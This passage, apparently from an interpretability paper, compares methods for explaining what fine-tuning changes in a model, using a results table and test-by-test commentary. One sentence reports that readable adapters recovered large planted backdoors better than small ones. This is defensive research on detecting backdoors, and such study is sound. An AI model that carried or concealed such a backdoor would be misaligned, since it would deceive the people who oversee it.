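| Weight decomposition | Not faced | Passed | Mixed | Not faced | Mixed | Failed |
| Readable adapters | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Not faced | Mixed |
| Circuit comparison | Mixed | Passed | Mixed | Passed | Failed | Passed |

A reading that passes has often been tested with only one or two experiments, and some claims are harder to check than others. For weight statistics and readable adapters, the sufficiency and transplant tests can be the same experiment, because keeping only part of an update is the same as adding that part to the base model. Passing that experiment doesn't identify which of the base model's computations the update relies on.

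The gates row combines several methods. The mixed result comes from learned gains on attention heads, which usually identified better places to intervene than random selection did. For TauGate, Ghasemlou reports no ablation, transplant, planted mechanism or comparison with random neurons. The failure on unfamiliar inputs comes from TauGate, whose gates, trained on rotated digits, helped just as much with upright ones.

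Weight decomposition failed its planted test on the small model with two redundant copying mechanisms. Results for readable adapters were mixed because the search recovered the larger planted backdoors much better than the smallest ones.

Circuit comparison failed on unfamiliar inputs, where the heads that explained multiple-choice answers accounted for few of the changes in free text. Its planted test involved two rules in one model rather than a model before and after fine-tuning. The letter-counting models that learned to add 1 to an old count would be a better test for all five methods, because the experimenters set up in advance which old computation the shortcut could reuse.
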